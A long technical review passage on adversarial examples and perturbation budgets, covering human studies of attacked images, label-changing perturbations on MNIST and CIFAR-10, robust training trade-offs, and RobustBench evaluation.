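Elsayed and colleagues wanted to know whether attacks that fool networks also influence people. They built attacks against ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. They chose a budget of 32 levels so that the changes would be large enough to notice but too small to change what the picture showed.

The 38 participants saw each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black and white patterns to interrupt processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Limiting the time made people less accurate even on unaltered pictures, so small effects were easier to measure.

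Participants made more mistakes when a picture contained the attack's noise, which pushed it towards the wrong class, than when it contained the same noise flipped upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues, who report these data as their first experiment, put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see a picture of an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog" at a budget of 40 levels, and be offered "cat" and "dog". They chose the class the attack targeted more than half of the time, so the noise did more than make the picture harder to recognise.

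Veerabadran and colleagues then tested budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels with unlimited viewing time. In three further experiments with about 390 people each, participants saw two altered versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class:

- In one experiment, the attack made one version more typical of its own class and the other less typical. Participants might have to say which of two cat pictures was more cat-like.
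- In another, one version contained an attack towards a different class and the other contained the same noise flipped left to right.
- In the last, the two versions contained attacks towards two different classes. Participants might have to say which of two omelette pictures looked more like a cat.

The last design is the most convincing because sharpness or visible damage alone can't explain the result. Participants were asked two different questions about the same pair of pictures, and their choices shifted with the question in the direction expected from the attack.

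The influence was small. On average across the four budgets, participants made the predicted choice about 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the first of these experiments and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. The effect grew with the budget but was measurable even at 2 levels, where participants in the last experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time. A network not used to build the attack did so 85.3% of the time.

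In the studies that tested whether people notice the noise, most could not see changes of 2 levels, so a change may influence people without their noticing it. But the experiments were designed to reveal very weak effects. Participants had to choose between two pictures of the same thing, with little besides the noise to guide their choice.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports only weak agreement between people and networks. The agreement varied greatly between participants and images, and fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for details such as which answers people could choose from. Veerabadran and colleagues' later study used subtler changes to natural photographs, so both sets of findings can be right.

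Veerabadran and colleagues also checked whether their changes altered what people saw in a picture. When participants had to classify a single image, they made relatively few mistakes even at 16 levels. The evidence is less clear at 32 levels. In a version of the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the flipped noise. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that noise of that size may have covered up parts people needed to tell the two animals apart.

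## Budgets that change the true label on MNIST

With photographs, people notice most changes of 16 levels but still name the object correctly. The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 allows changes that anyone can see, so the important question is whether people still read the same digit. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that some changes within the budget turn one digit into another, while a robust model still gives the original label.

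### The smallest change that gives an image a new label

Take an image x with true label y. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change after which people would assign the image to a different class:

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : people assign x + δ to a class other than y }

Changes that make the image unreadable, such as turning it uniformly grey, don't count as changing its label to another digit, because people then don't assign it to any class.

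Every image has its own ε*(x), which nobody can calculate because it depends on what people would answer. Researchers can only find upper limits. If people read a 3 as an 8 after a change of 0.35, then ε*(x) for that 3 is at most 0.35. A budget slightly above 0.5 is enough to replace any digit with a faint grey version of any other, so no image has an ε*(x) much above 0.5, as long as people can make out the faint digit.

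Suppose a model gives the answer y everywhere within a budget ε of x, and ε is larger than ε*(x). Then people would put at least one image within the budget in another class, and the model is wrong about that image. This follows from the definitions, regardless of how the model was trained. Such an image is an invariance adversarial example, meaning that the model keeps its answer when people change theirs. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, which changes only the model's answer.

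### Why a smaller budget leaves other errors

Setting the budget below ε*(x) avoids changing the true label, but it excludes many ordinary adversarial examples. Shifting a digit one pixel to the right turns some pixels from black to white, an L∞ change of 1, yet people still read the same digit. A model can be perfectly robust at a budget of 0.2 and still misclassify the shifted image.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. The L∞ norm is not aligned on MNIST, because the shifted digit is at distance 1 while some digits with a new label are at 0.3 or 0.4. The researchers note the same mismatch for natural images. When a distance is not aligned, no budget prevents both kinds of error. If the budget is below ε*(x), a model can still misclassify more distant images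 that keep their label. If the budget is ε*(x) or larger, a model that is robust across all of it must misclassify the nearest image with a new label.

One could look for a better distance than L∞. But the paper proves a lemma that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with people. A short argument shows why:

- Suppose someone has an aligned distance for digits. They can take one labelled example of each digit and give any new image the label of the closest example. Alignment guarantees that the example of the correct class is closer than the other nine, so the label is always right.
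- Suppose instead that someone has a perfect classifier. They can define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives both the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned.

A researcher with a distance perfectly aligned with human judgement would therefore already have a perfect classifier and would not need robust training. But the lemma only covers perfect alignment, so a distance that matched human judgement imperfectly, but better than L∞ does, could still reduce both kinds of error.

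### Turning one digit into another

The same five researchers, with Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen as first author, had described a way to make such images a year earlier in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Under L∞, it works as follows:

1. Take a test image and choose a class that it could plausibly turn into. For a 1, this was always a 7 or a 4.
2. Make many variants of the training images in that class by rotating them up to 20 degrees, shifting them up to six pixels, slanting them up to 20% and resizing them by up to 50%. People should still read each variant as the same digit.
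3. Find the variant closest to the test image.
4. Move each pixel of the test image towards the matching pixel of that variant, by at most the budget.

Pixels that already match stay as they are. Lining up the two digits first makes their strokes overlap, so fewer pixels have to change.

The procedure takes several minutes per image. It never uses the model, so an attacker doesn't need access to it, and researchers can test every model on the same images.

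### How often people changed their answer

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed 40 evaluators 100 automatically generated examples and 50 made by hand in a pixel editor. They treated a label as agreed if at least 70% of the people who saw an image chose it.

| Budget | How the images were made | Images that people gave a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Automatically | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
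| 0.4 | Automatically | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

Careless reading doesn't explain these rates. In the 2019 study, 100 of the 200 images were unaltered digits. All evaluators labelled the same 98 of these correctly, and more than 90% labelled each of the other two correctly.

The 21% may rest on a looser rule than 70% agreement. Jacobsen and colleagues give the same figure in a table, but they report in the text that people agreed on a new label for only 14 of the 100 images, agreed on the original label for 74, and reached no agreement on 12. They probably based the table on the most common answer for each image, which is how they sort images into successes and failures elsewhere. At 0.3, the automated method therefore changed the label of about one digit in seven under the strict rule and one in five under the looser one. The 26% for the hand-made images is also uncertain, because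 it represents only 13 of 50 images.

All four rates are lower bounds on the share of digits that can change class within the budget, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed. At a budget of 0.4, the gap between 37% and 88% shows how much the automated method missed.

Contrast probably explains why 0.4 is so much worse than 0.3. At 0.3, a stroke the attacker tries to erase is still at 0.7, while a newly drawn stroke reaches only 0.3, so the old digit stands out. At 0.4, the two strokes are at 0.6 and 0.4, which are much harder to tell apart.

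These results also imply a limit on how well a person could score on the standard test, which always counts the original label as correct. Someone who read every altered digit as most people do would score at most 74% to 86% at 0.3, depending on the images and the rule used. The network in Mądry and colleagues' contest scored 88.00% against the best attack. If the samples are representative, part of its score comes from giving answers people would reject. At 0.4, on the hand-made images, the same reader would score at most 12%.

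### A certified model that is provably wrong

The model that Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested at 0.4 was provably accurate on almost 88% of the test set at that budget. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) had trained it in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, using a method that combines two ways of calculating how far a network's outputs can move. They could not certify a correct prediction for the remaining 12.06% of test images.

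The model agreed with people on 63% of the automated altered digits and 12% of the hand-made ones. (The paper's introduction gives 60% for the automated examples.) These figures equal 100% minus the label-change rates of 37% and 88%, so a model that always gave the original label would produce the same result.

The proof is still correct. It guarantees that the prediction stays at y for every image within 0.4 of a certified digit, and it doesn't depend on how people would label those images. If an attacker changes a certified 3 by at most 0.4 so that people read it as an 8, the proof guarantees that the model will still classify it as a 3. The attacker can know this without running the model, and so can be more certain of the error than with an uncertified model.

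Robustness scores barely reflect how often a larger budget changes the true label. When Zhang and colleagues raised the budget from 0.3 to 0.4, their error rate rose from 7.02% to 12.06%, which looks like a modest increase for a stronger guarantee. Between the same two budgets, the share of hand-made digits with a new label rose from 26% to 88%.

### Whether robust training makes it worse

An undefended model can also misclassify these images, so Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues compared models on the automated examples at 0.3 that had changed people's answers. An undefended network gave the new label for 33% of them and a PGD-trained network for 0%.

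Only about 21 images had passed that filter, so 33% is seven images. If the two networks were equally likely to be the one that agreed with people, all seven differences would favour the same network about one time in 64. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. The 2019 paper is another reason for caution, because in that version the undefended network also agreed with people on 0% of the L∞ examples, and the only correct answer from any model came from a network trained with PGD under L2.

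Jacobsen and colleagues changed people's answers more often when they limited the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change. This attack altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average and succeeded on 55% of images. On those images, a defense built to resist such changes agreed with people 38% of the time, compared with 54% for the undefended network. But one of the robust models by Schott and colleagues reached 58%, so robustness did not always reduce agreement with people.

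*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence. It tested the network design used by Mądry and colleagues on 100 hand-made examples released with the 2020 study. After ordinary training, the network's labels matched people's on 80.0% of them. PGD training at 0.3 lowered this to 57.9%, while raising accuracy under PGD attack from 0.0% to 88.9%. The experiment covers only one network design, but the effect was large and in the direction that Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues had reported.

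A similar effect appears in language models. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, attacked models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One attack replaced words with synonyms, which should leave the correct answer alone. The other replaced a single word with its opposite, which should usually change it. They then trained the models to withstand synonyms, using either a certified method called SAFER or a form of adversarial training called A2T:

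| Model and training | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT, SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 10.0% | 67.2% |

SAFER gave the most protection against synonyms but made both models more vulnerable to antonyms. A2T gave less protection and caused almost no increase in antonym vulnerability, so the increase may only become noticeable when training strongly encourages invariance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an antonym doesn't always change the correct answer, which makes the antonym figures less reliable than those based on human labels.

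Networks can be excessively invariant even without robust training. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) gradually changed photographs until they looked almost exactly like a different class, while keeping the network confident in the original one. This worked on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The changes went far beyond any standard budget, so they reveal a weakness in the networks but don't show that the budgets are too large.

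*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) extends the idea to graphs, which are data about linked items. People can't easily label an altered graph by looking at it, so the paper uses a reference classifier to decide when the true label has changed. The paper calls a model over-robust if its prediction stays the same after that change.

### Why ordinary test scores miss the problem

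A model can ignore differences people care about and still score well on ordinary test images. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues explain that this is possible because standard datasets contain features that predict the label reliably within the dataset but don't capture the general task. They call these features overly robust because they stay the same under changes that would lead people to choose another label.

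MNIST digits are centred, similar in size and almost purely black and white. Two digits of different classes nearly always have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other, which puts them almost 1 apart under L∞. The faint, half-erased digits that people relabel at a budget of 0.4 lie in the gap between classes. There are no test images in that gap, so a model's predictions there don't affect its accuracy on the test images.

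Jacobsen and colleagues show the same thing with an artificial problem that has a known correct answer. Each input is a point with 500 coordinates that lies on one of two spheres around the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The model has to tell which sphere the point is on, but it ignores ten of the coordinates. It is still right on nearly 100% of randomly chosen points, because those ten coordinates account for only about 2% of the squared length. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by increasing only the ten ignored coordinates. This changes the true class but not the model's answer, because the coordinates the model uses stay the same.

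Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues argue that data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training images, could reduce both excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance.

### Training against both kinds of error

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) proposes a different goal from ordinary adversarial training. The model's probabilities for an altered image x′ should match the true label probabilities at x′, whereas the usual definition uses those at the original image x. If the alteration changes the class people would assign, a model that changes its prediction to match would then count as correct. But the researcher has to know or estimate how people would label x′, and the lemma suggests that this is difficult in general.

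Rauter and colleagues tried to supply those labels directly. They made 500 altered digits with the 2020 algorithm and found that it did not label them correctly, so they asked ten people to label the images and used the most common answer. They then compared training with each set of labels:

| Training | Unaltered digits | PGD at 0.3 | Hand-made examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
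| PGD | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD, then altered digits with the algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| PGD, then altered digits with people's labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| PGD and altered digits together, with people's labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The rates in the 2020 study come from people's answers, so the faulty labels don't affect them. But the faulty labels do make it unsafe to use the algorithm to produce training data unless people check the data.

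Training on both kinds of example gave the best compromise. Compared with training on PGD alone, it scored 9.9 points lower under PGD and 13.1 points higher on the hand-made examples. Rauter and colleagues calculate that this is the best of their models if invariance examples make up between 43% and 90% of the attacks. Results fluctuated during training, and one intermediate version reached 87% and 76% on the two tests.

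Chen and colleagues had more success with text, where a program can produce both kinds of example from lists of synonyms and antonyms. Their method trains the model to represent a sentence and its synonym version similarly, and the antonym version differently. With BERT, antonym attacks succeeded about 35% of the time and synonym attacks about 26%, both less often than with ordinary training. SAFER still did much better against synonym attacks alone. A model can thus resist both attacks better than it would with ordinary training, but it has to lose some of the protection possible against one of them.

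None of these methods determines what the MNIST budget should be. Jacobsen and colleagues advise researchers to choose budgets carefully and say a single value for a whole dataset may be hard to justify, because some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others. A limit of 0.3 is too large for the digits that people relabelled in these studies, but it may be smaller than necessary for other digits.

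## Whether the true label survives on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On MNIST, an attacker can turn some digits into others within the usual budget. The budgets for photographs are much smaller, but nobody chose them by checking whether people would still give the altered pictures their original labels. Researchers have since tested this by measuring how far apart images of different classes are and by asking people to label attacked images.

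### Distances between images of different classes

With a budget of ε, two images of different classes can be perturbed into the same image if they lie within 2ε of each other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched four datasets for such pairs by measuring the L∞ distance from every training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine kinds of animal.

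| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Budget at which two of these images could first meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27 levels) |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12 levels) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 (23 levels) |

(The last column is half the smaller distance. The figures leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.)

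All the standard budgets pass this test. On CIFAR-10, a budget more than three times the usual 8/255 would also pass. Yang and colleagues compared their distances with budgets of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet, but the larger budgets of 0.3 and 16/255, respectively, pass too.

They then proved that a perfectly robust classifier exists for any data with such gaps. It finds the distance from an image to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. Suppose an attacker changes a CIFAR-10 picture of a frog by up to 8 levels. Every image of another class was at least 54 levels from the original, so it is at least 46 levels from the changed picture. The original frog is at most 8 levels away, so the classifier still labels the picture "frog".

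This classifier needs a copy of every member of each class, including the test image the attacker started from. Without that image, the nearest picture to a new frog might be a deer, and the classifier would be wrong before any attack. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes a similar point with a family of artificial problems. Each problem has a perfectly robust classifier, and it is easy to learn to classify unaltered examples perfectly, but the robust classifier may be impossible to learn from the available data.

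### Why wide gaps don't protect the label

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial example to show how misleading the distances can be. One feature matches the label 95% of the time, and thousands of others are each very weakly correlated with it. Together, the weak features can be used to identify the class more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each of them a little can make them look exactly like the other class's. Any classifier that is right on 99% of unaltered examples is then right on at most 19% of attacked ones.

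With 3,000 weak features, shifting each by about 0.11 is enough that someone who knew the data's exact statistics would assign most of the attacked examples to the other class. The data would still pass the distance test easily, because two randomly chosen examples will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature.

The test also misses label changes that people have confirmed. MNIST passes at 0.3, although people relabelled some of the digits altered at that budget. The true label changes when an attacker produces any picture that people would name differently, even if that picture isn't in the dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there may be dogs that look like cats but say such images mostly do not occur in these datasets, which does not prevent an attacker from creating them.

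### What people see at 8/255

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used human judgments to test whether the true label survives. They first trained a CIFAR-10 network, mostly on synthetic images, that withstood AutoAttack at 8/255 on 73.71% of the test set. They kept the 2,629 attacked images that fooled it.

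Three members of the research team then labelled each of these images, choosing among the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, which can interpret images, did the same. The three people also labelled the unaltered originals.

If the people were right about all 7,371 attacked images that the network had classified correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. This implies that they gave the original label to about 64% of the images they saw. GPT-4 gave the original label to 44%.

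Some correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore called an image valid only if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, they called invalid. They divided these into two kinds:

- Deceptive images made up 39% of the invalid ones, or about 284. The network and a majority of the people gave the same wrong answer.
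- Ambiguous images showed no clear object.

By the standard used for MNIST, only the deceptive images count as label changes, and they make up about 2.8% of the test set. This is far below the rate for MNIST at a budget of 0.3, but it shows that 8/255 does not always preserve the label.

The true share could be higher. AutoAttack searched for images that would fool the network, so any effect on people was incidental. Also, nobody labelled the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right.

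### Changed labels or pictures that were already hard

CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and people misread some of them even without an attack. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compares the official labels with a large set of human answers and identifies test images that people find hard to recognise, along with a few that appear to be mislabelled.

In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, and every participant's accuracy fell by at least 21%. Participants classified 89% of the originals correctly if the 25% is a difference in percentage points, or 85% if it is a relative drop. The attack therefore accounts for roughly 60% to 70% of their errors on the attacked images, and they would probably have made the rest anyway. Across the whole test set, the attack added errors on about 6% of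 images.

This comparison has some weaknesses. The three participants labelled the attacked pictures before the originals, so they may have done better on the originals because they had already seen a version of them. They also all worked on the project. Bartoldson and colleagues call the study small-scale and have put some of the images in a public quiz so that others can add their answers.

### The predicted ceiling of about 90%

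The same paper arrives at a limit near 90% in a second way, which involves no people. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, leaving E, the loss that scaling cannot remove. For synthetic images as good as real ones, they estimated E at 0.48. They found that accuracy was close to 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, which gives a ceiling of 89.8% at L = 0.48.

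Even that ceiling is far out of reach, since they estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that invalid images make perfect robustness impossible on this benchmark. I think the close agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence that they have the same cause. A second version of the team's formula puts E at 0.52, which lowers the ceiling to 86.8%, and both versions extrapolate well beyond the accuracy of any network the team trained. The human figure also includes errors that people would have made without an attack. Networks need not share those errors, since the best ones score close to 100% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

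The claim of impossibility also conflicts with the result of Yang and colleagues, whose classifier would score 100% at 8/255 on the same test set by giving every altered picture its original label, including a picture of a horse that now looks like a dog. A score above 90% is therefore possible in principle, but some of the last few points would come from answers that most people would reject.

The number of points depends on how one treats the ambiguous images. On attacks like those in the study, someone who classified every valid image correctly and missed every invalid one would score 92.7%. Someone who missed only the deceptive images would score 97.2%.

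Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. But they looked for invalid images only among those the network had got wrong, so removing them could only raise its score. An attack on another network would produce different images, so the same list of removals might not apply. A fair comparison might need new human labels for every defense.

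### Label changes at larger budgets

Sharif and colleagues tested how people label CIFAR-10 pictures altered within a budget of 0.1, or 25.5 levels. They attacked the network trained by Mądry and colleagues with two versions of PGD. After each step, one version adjusted the picture to make it structurally more similar to the original, and the other made it less similar. Separate groups of participants labelled the unaltered pictures and each kind of attacked picture. Sharif and colleagues ran a second study with an L2 distance of 6, which is 12 times the standard budget.

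| Size of the change | Unaltered | Attack that preserves structure | Attack that disrupts structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| L2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |

At the same L∞ budget, people gave the original label more than twice as often for one kind of attack as for the other. Testing with only one kind of attack can therefore make a budget look much safer than it is.

The budget of 0.1 also narrowly passes the distance test, which CIFAR-10 fails only above 0.106. The human results support Carlini's objection that DeepSec's budget of 0.1 was too large, but they do not show how often people agreed on a new class. Average confidence fell from 4.45 to 3.04 out of 5 under the more disruptive attack, so many participants may have been unsure what they were looking at.

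Tsipras and colleagues thought that changes of 32/255 can alter an image's class, but they did not test this with human viewers. They did notice that attacks on ordinary networks looked like noise, whereas attacks on robust networks added recognisable features of another class.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this difference on people. They altered 224 × 224 photographs from Restricted ImageNet by an L2 distance of up to 30. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal.

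When Gaziv and colleagues used a robust network to generate the attacks, about 90% of people's answers at the largest budget no longer matched the original class. When the attack aimed for a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Attacks of the same size generated with an ordinary network had very little effect, and blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal didn't work either. Changing the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference, so the effect does not seem to depend on a brief glimpse.

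These changes are large by the standards of robustness research, although Gaziv and colleagues call them small because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance. An L2 distance of 30 is ten times the usual ImageNet budget of 3, and spread evenly it changes every value by about 20 levels. A perturbation within 16/255 has an L2 norm of at most 24.3, so the experiment is not evidence that labels change at 4/255 or 16/255.

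The risk to labels appears to grow as defenses improve. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's true label does not depend on the network, but an attacker can find it much more easily with a robust network. Researchers who inspected attacks on ordinary networks could reasonably have concluded that 8/255 was safe. Bartoldson and colleagues found their deceptive pictures by attacking a network much more robust than those available in 2017.

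### What remains unclear on ImageNet

Restricted ImageNet leaves out the hardest part of the question, whether a small perturbation can turn one dog breed into another, because it combines 118 ImageNet classes into a single "dog" class. On the full dataset, changing the breed changes the label, and it might take a much smaller perturbation than turning a dog into a crab. Yang and colleagues treated all dogs as one class when they measured distances, so their results don't show how small that perturbation could be.

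*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) reports that people agreed with 22.01% of the answers that networks gave on attacked ImageNet photographs, all of which the networks had classified correctly before the attack. People may have accepted some of these answers for the unaltered photographs too, because a photograph can contain several objects and someone who isn't an expert on dogs may accept the name of a similar breed. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of labels that the attack changed.

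Bartoldson and colleagues do not establish how much invalid images affect benchmarks other than CIFAR-10. The assumption that ImageNet labels survive at 4/255 is plausible for broad categories, since a change of four levels is small and many people do not notice it. The assumption needs a direct test for classes that differ only in fine detail.

### Training at 16/255 and above

Some researchers have trained CIFAR-10 defenses at budgets where label changes are more likely. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that ordinary adversarial training hardly reduced the loss at large budgets, even on the training images. They solved this by starting from a network already trained at 8/255 and training it for five more passes through the data at the larger budget.

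| Training budget | Unaltered images | PGD at 8/255 | PGD at 16/255 | PGD at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

The network trained at 32/255 recognised only a third of unaltered pictures, and its 16% accuracy under attack is not much better than the 10% expected from guessing. Shaeiri and colleagues also managed to train MNIST networks at budgets of 0.5 and above, which are large enough to turn any digit into the same uniform grey image. The training attack must have missed that image, so a low training loss at a large budget does not prove robustness.

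Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, offer a different explanation for the loss of accuracy. At 16/255, an attack can make a frog look partly like a deer, but ordinary adversarial training still requires the answer "frog". The network has to ignore features that it needs to recognise real deer. They compared several existing methods, including TRADES, which trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and its altered version:

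| Method | Training budget | Unaltered images | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 8/255 | 81.1% | 49.0% | 15.8% |
| PGD training | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.6% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.6% | 10.1% |

TRADES did worse at 16/255 when trained at 16/255 than when trained at 8/255. Conflicting labels and the optimisation problems that Shaeiri and colleagues describe may each partly explain this, but the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

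Addepalli and colleagues divide the images within a budget into those that keep the label people would give and those that change it. Ideally, a model would give the original answer for the first group and the new answer for the second, with no requirement for pictures that people can't classify. Asking people to sort images during training would be far too slow, so their method creates each kind of image by a different attack:

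1. To make images that may change the label, they run a gradient attack on the network being trained. Because the network is already fairly robust, the result tends to look like another class. The training target is a mixture of the network's output for the original and its output for a version attacked at the same or a larger budget.
2. To make images that keep the label, they add a penalty for visible difference, measured by a second network. The attack maximises the classification loss minus λ times this difference. The training target is the network's output for the original.

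Addepalli and colleagues choose λ as the smallest penalty that makes most attacked images keep their label. The second network also has to be robust, because an ordinary one could not distinguish the two kinds of image. The training budget starts at 4/255 and gradually rises to 16/255, and training alternates between the two attacks once the budget passes 12/255. They report better results than earlier methods at both 8/255 and 16/255.

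The method relies on the network's own predictions in place of human judgement. If the network mistakes an altered frog for a deer when people still see a frog, the first kind of training reinforces the mistake. The method also assumes that every change of up to 12 levels is imperceptible and leaves the true label unchanged. But viewers in other studies often noticed changes of 8 levels, and the deceptive images found by Bartoldson and colleagues were within 8 levels.

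At 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues test with attacks that don't follow gradients, because these are more likely to preserve the label. That suits their goal, but their scores there measure resistance to only some of the changes the budget allows. At 8/255, they use the strongest attacks available and count every success as an error by the model.

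## What a fixed budget does to comparisons between defenses

A budget that occasionally changes an image's true label can still be a useful test condition if everyone uses the same one. RobustBench has provided a shared test condition since 2020. Croce and colleagues started it because, after more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, it was often unclear which defenses worked and which had only survived a weak attack.

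### How RobustBench tests a defense

Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier papers, assuming that perturbations within them don't change an image's true label. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, both have limits of 8/255 and 0.5, while ImageNet has 4/255. In the same year, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, wrote that they knew of no reasons given for the standard values. The papers that introduced 8/255 and 4/255 mostly support this.

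Each defense faces AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and tries to raise the usual training loss.
2. The same attack with a loss based on the gaps between the model's class scores. A defense can't weaken this attack just by multiplying all its scores by a large number.
3. An attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
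4. Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and needs no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify, and none of them needs tuning. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that have gradients that are generally zero, make random choices while classifying, or solve an optimisation problem for each image. They argue that such designs often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that testing them properly requires an attack built for the particular defense. Their rule about gradients would exclude the black-or-white rounding that worked so well on MNIST.

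AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a defense that follows the rules. One model, from a paper on a method called k-winners-take-all, had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Square Attack had lowered its accuracy by over ten points more than the attacks with full access to the model. This was suspicious because more access should make an attack stronger. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. The leaderboard therefore ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

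Proofs and additional attacks can both help show how much AutoAttack misses. The leaderboard includes a CIFAR-10 network trained with the certified method that Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested on MNIST. Its accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack and provably at least 32.24% under any attack within the budget, so no such attack could lower its score by more than 0.4 points. Most entries have no such proof, but researchers can test them with more attacks, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues did in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026). On 13 models that they had not used to choose the attacks, their larger collection did worse than AutoAttack by an average of 0.2 points under L∞ but better by an average of 1.5 points under L2. It cut one ImageNet model's accuracy under L2 from 20.3% to 15.5%. The L∞ rankings therefore seem more reliable than the L2 ones.

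### From 44% to 74% at 8/255

In April 2026, the top three entries on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 all dated from 2024. A network by Bartoldson and colleagues led with 73.71%. MeanSparse, a method applied to the same network, came second with 73.10%, and a smaller network by Bartoldson and colleagues came third with 71.59%. MeanSparse scored 75.28% on AutoAttack alone, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to it lowered its score.

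Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% in 2017 with 20 steps of PGD. Their entry on the leaderboard scores 44.04% under AutoAttack, so the record has risen by almost 30 points on the same test:

| Publication year | Best robust accuracy so far | Same network on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
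| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

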